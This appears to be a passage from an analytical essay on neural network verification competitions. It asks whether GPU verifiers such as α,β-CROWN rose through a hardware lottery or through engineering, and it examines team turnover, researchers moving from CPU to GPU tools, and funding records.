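The change seems to owe more to engineering than to a lucky fit between algorithm and hardware. Bound propagation with fixed slopes suited GPUs from the start, but its bounds were too loose to win competitions. It became competitive after researchers added ideas from linear programming, MIP solvers and branch and bound, all of which came from CPU-based work in the field.

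Hardware still influenced which ideas researchers developed. A constraint that fits into the backward pass adds little computation, whereas a technique that needs irregular, step-by-step logic is much harder to move to a GPU. Hooker asks how far researchers "implicitly overfit to ideas that operationalize well on available hardware". In her example, capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs. The simplex method is similarly better suited to CPUs. Some good ideas for verification may have received little attention for this reason, but rankings can't show whether this happened because they include only tools that were built.

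First-order linear programming (LP) solvers now run well on GPUs, so LP-based verification could be used to test whether a losing method would catch up on suitable hardware. The 2026 tool descriptions mention the solvers Gurobi, GLPK and HiGHS, but no first-order LP solver running on a GPU. If a verifier built around such a solver matched α,β-CROWN, the case for a hardware lottery would be much stronger.

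### Whether CPU research lost people or money

The participant lists do not show a mass departure of CPU teams after the first GPU victory. Four of the nine tools that used the CPU machine in 2021 returned in 2022, compared with one of the three GPU tools. One of the two GPU tools that did not return was ERAN, whose group at ETH Zurich entered MN-BaB instead.

Over a longer period, several people who had worked on CPU tools moved to GPU verifiers. Christopher Brix developed Debona, a CPU tool based on VeriNet, and later worked on BICCOS. Elena Botoeva helped develop the method behind Venus and is now one of Bright's two developers. David Shriver entered a counterexample finder on the CPU machine in 2021 and Agate on a GPU machine in 2026. Stanley Bak began working on Vibecheck after nnenum, though he is still on the nnenum team. A hardware lottery would produce such moves, but researchers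 might also sensibly have moved because GPU tools gave better results. None of these examples shows that anyone had to abandon a promising CPU method.

Research on CPU-based verifiers has also continued outside the competition. Marabou was absent from the last two competitions, but researchers published several extensions of Reluplex and Marabou in 2026, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) names Marabou alongside α,β-CROWN and PyRAT as an example of a current verifier.

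Funding is less well documented. The competition reports acknowledge support from the US Air Force, the National Science Foundation, DARPA and several private sponsors but do not break down the funding by method. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab paid for the teams' test runs in 2022 on both CPU and GPU machines. These records cannot show whether CPU research lost funding as GPU verifiers took the top places in the ranking.
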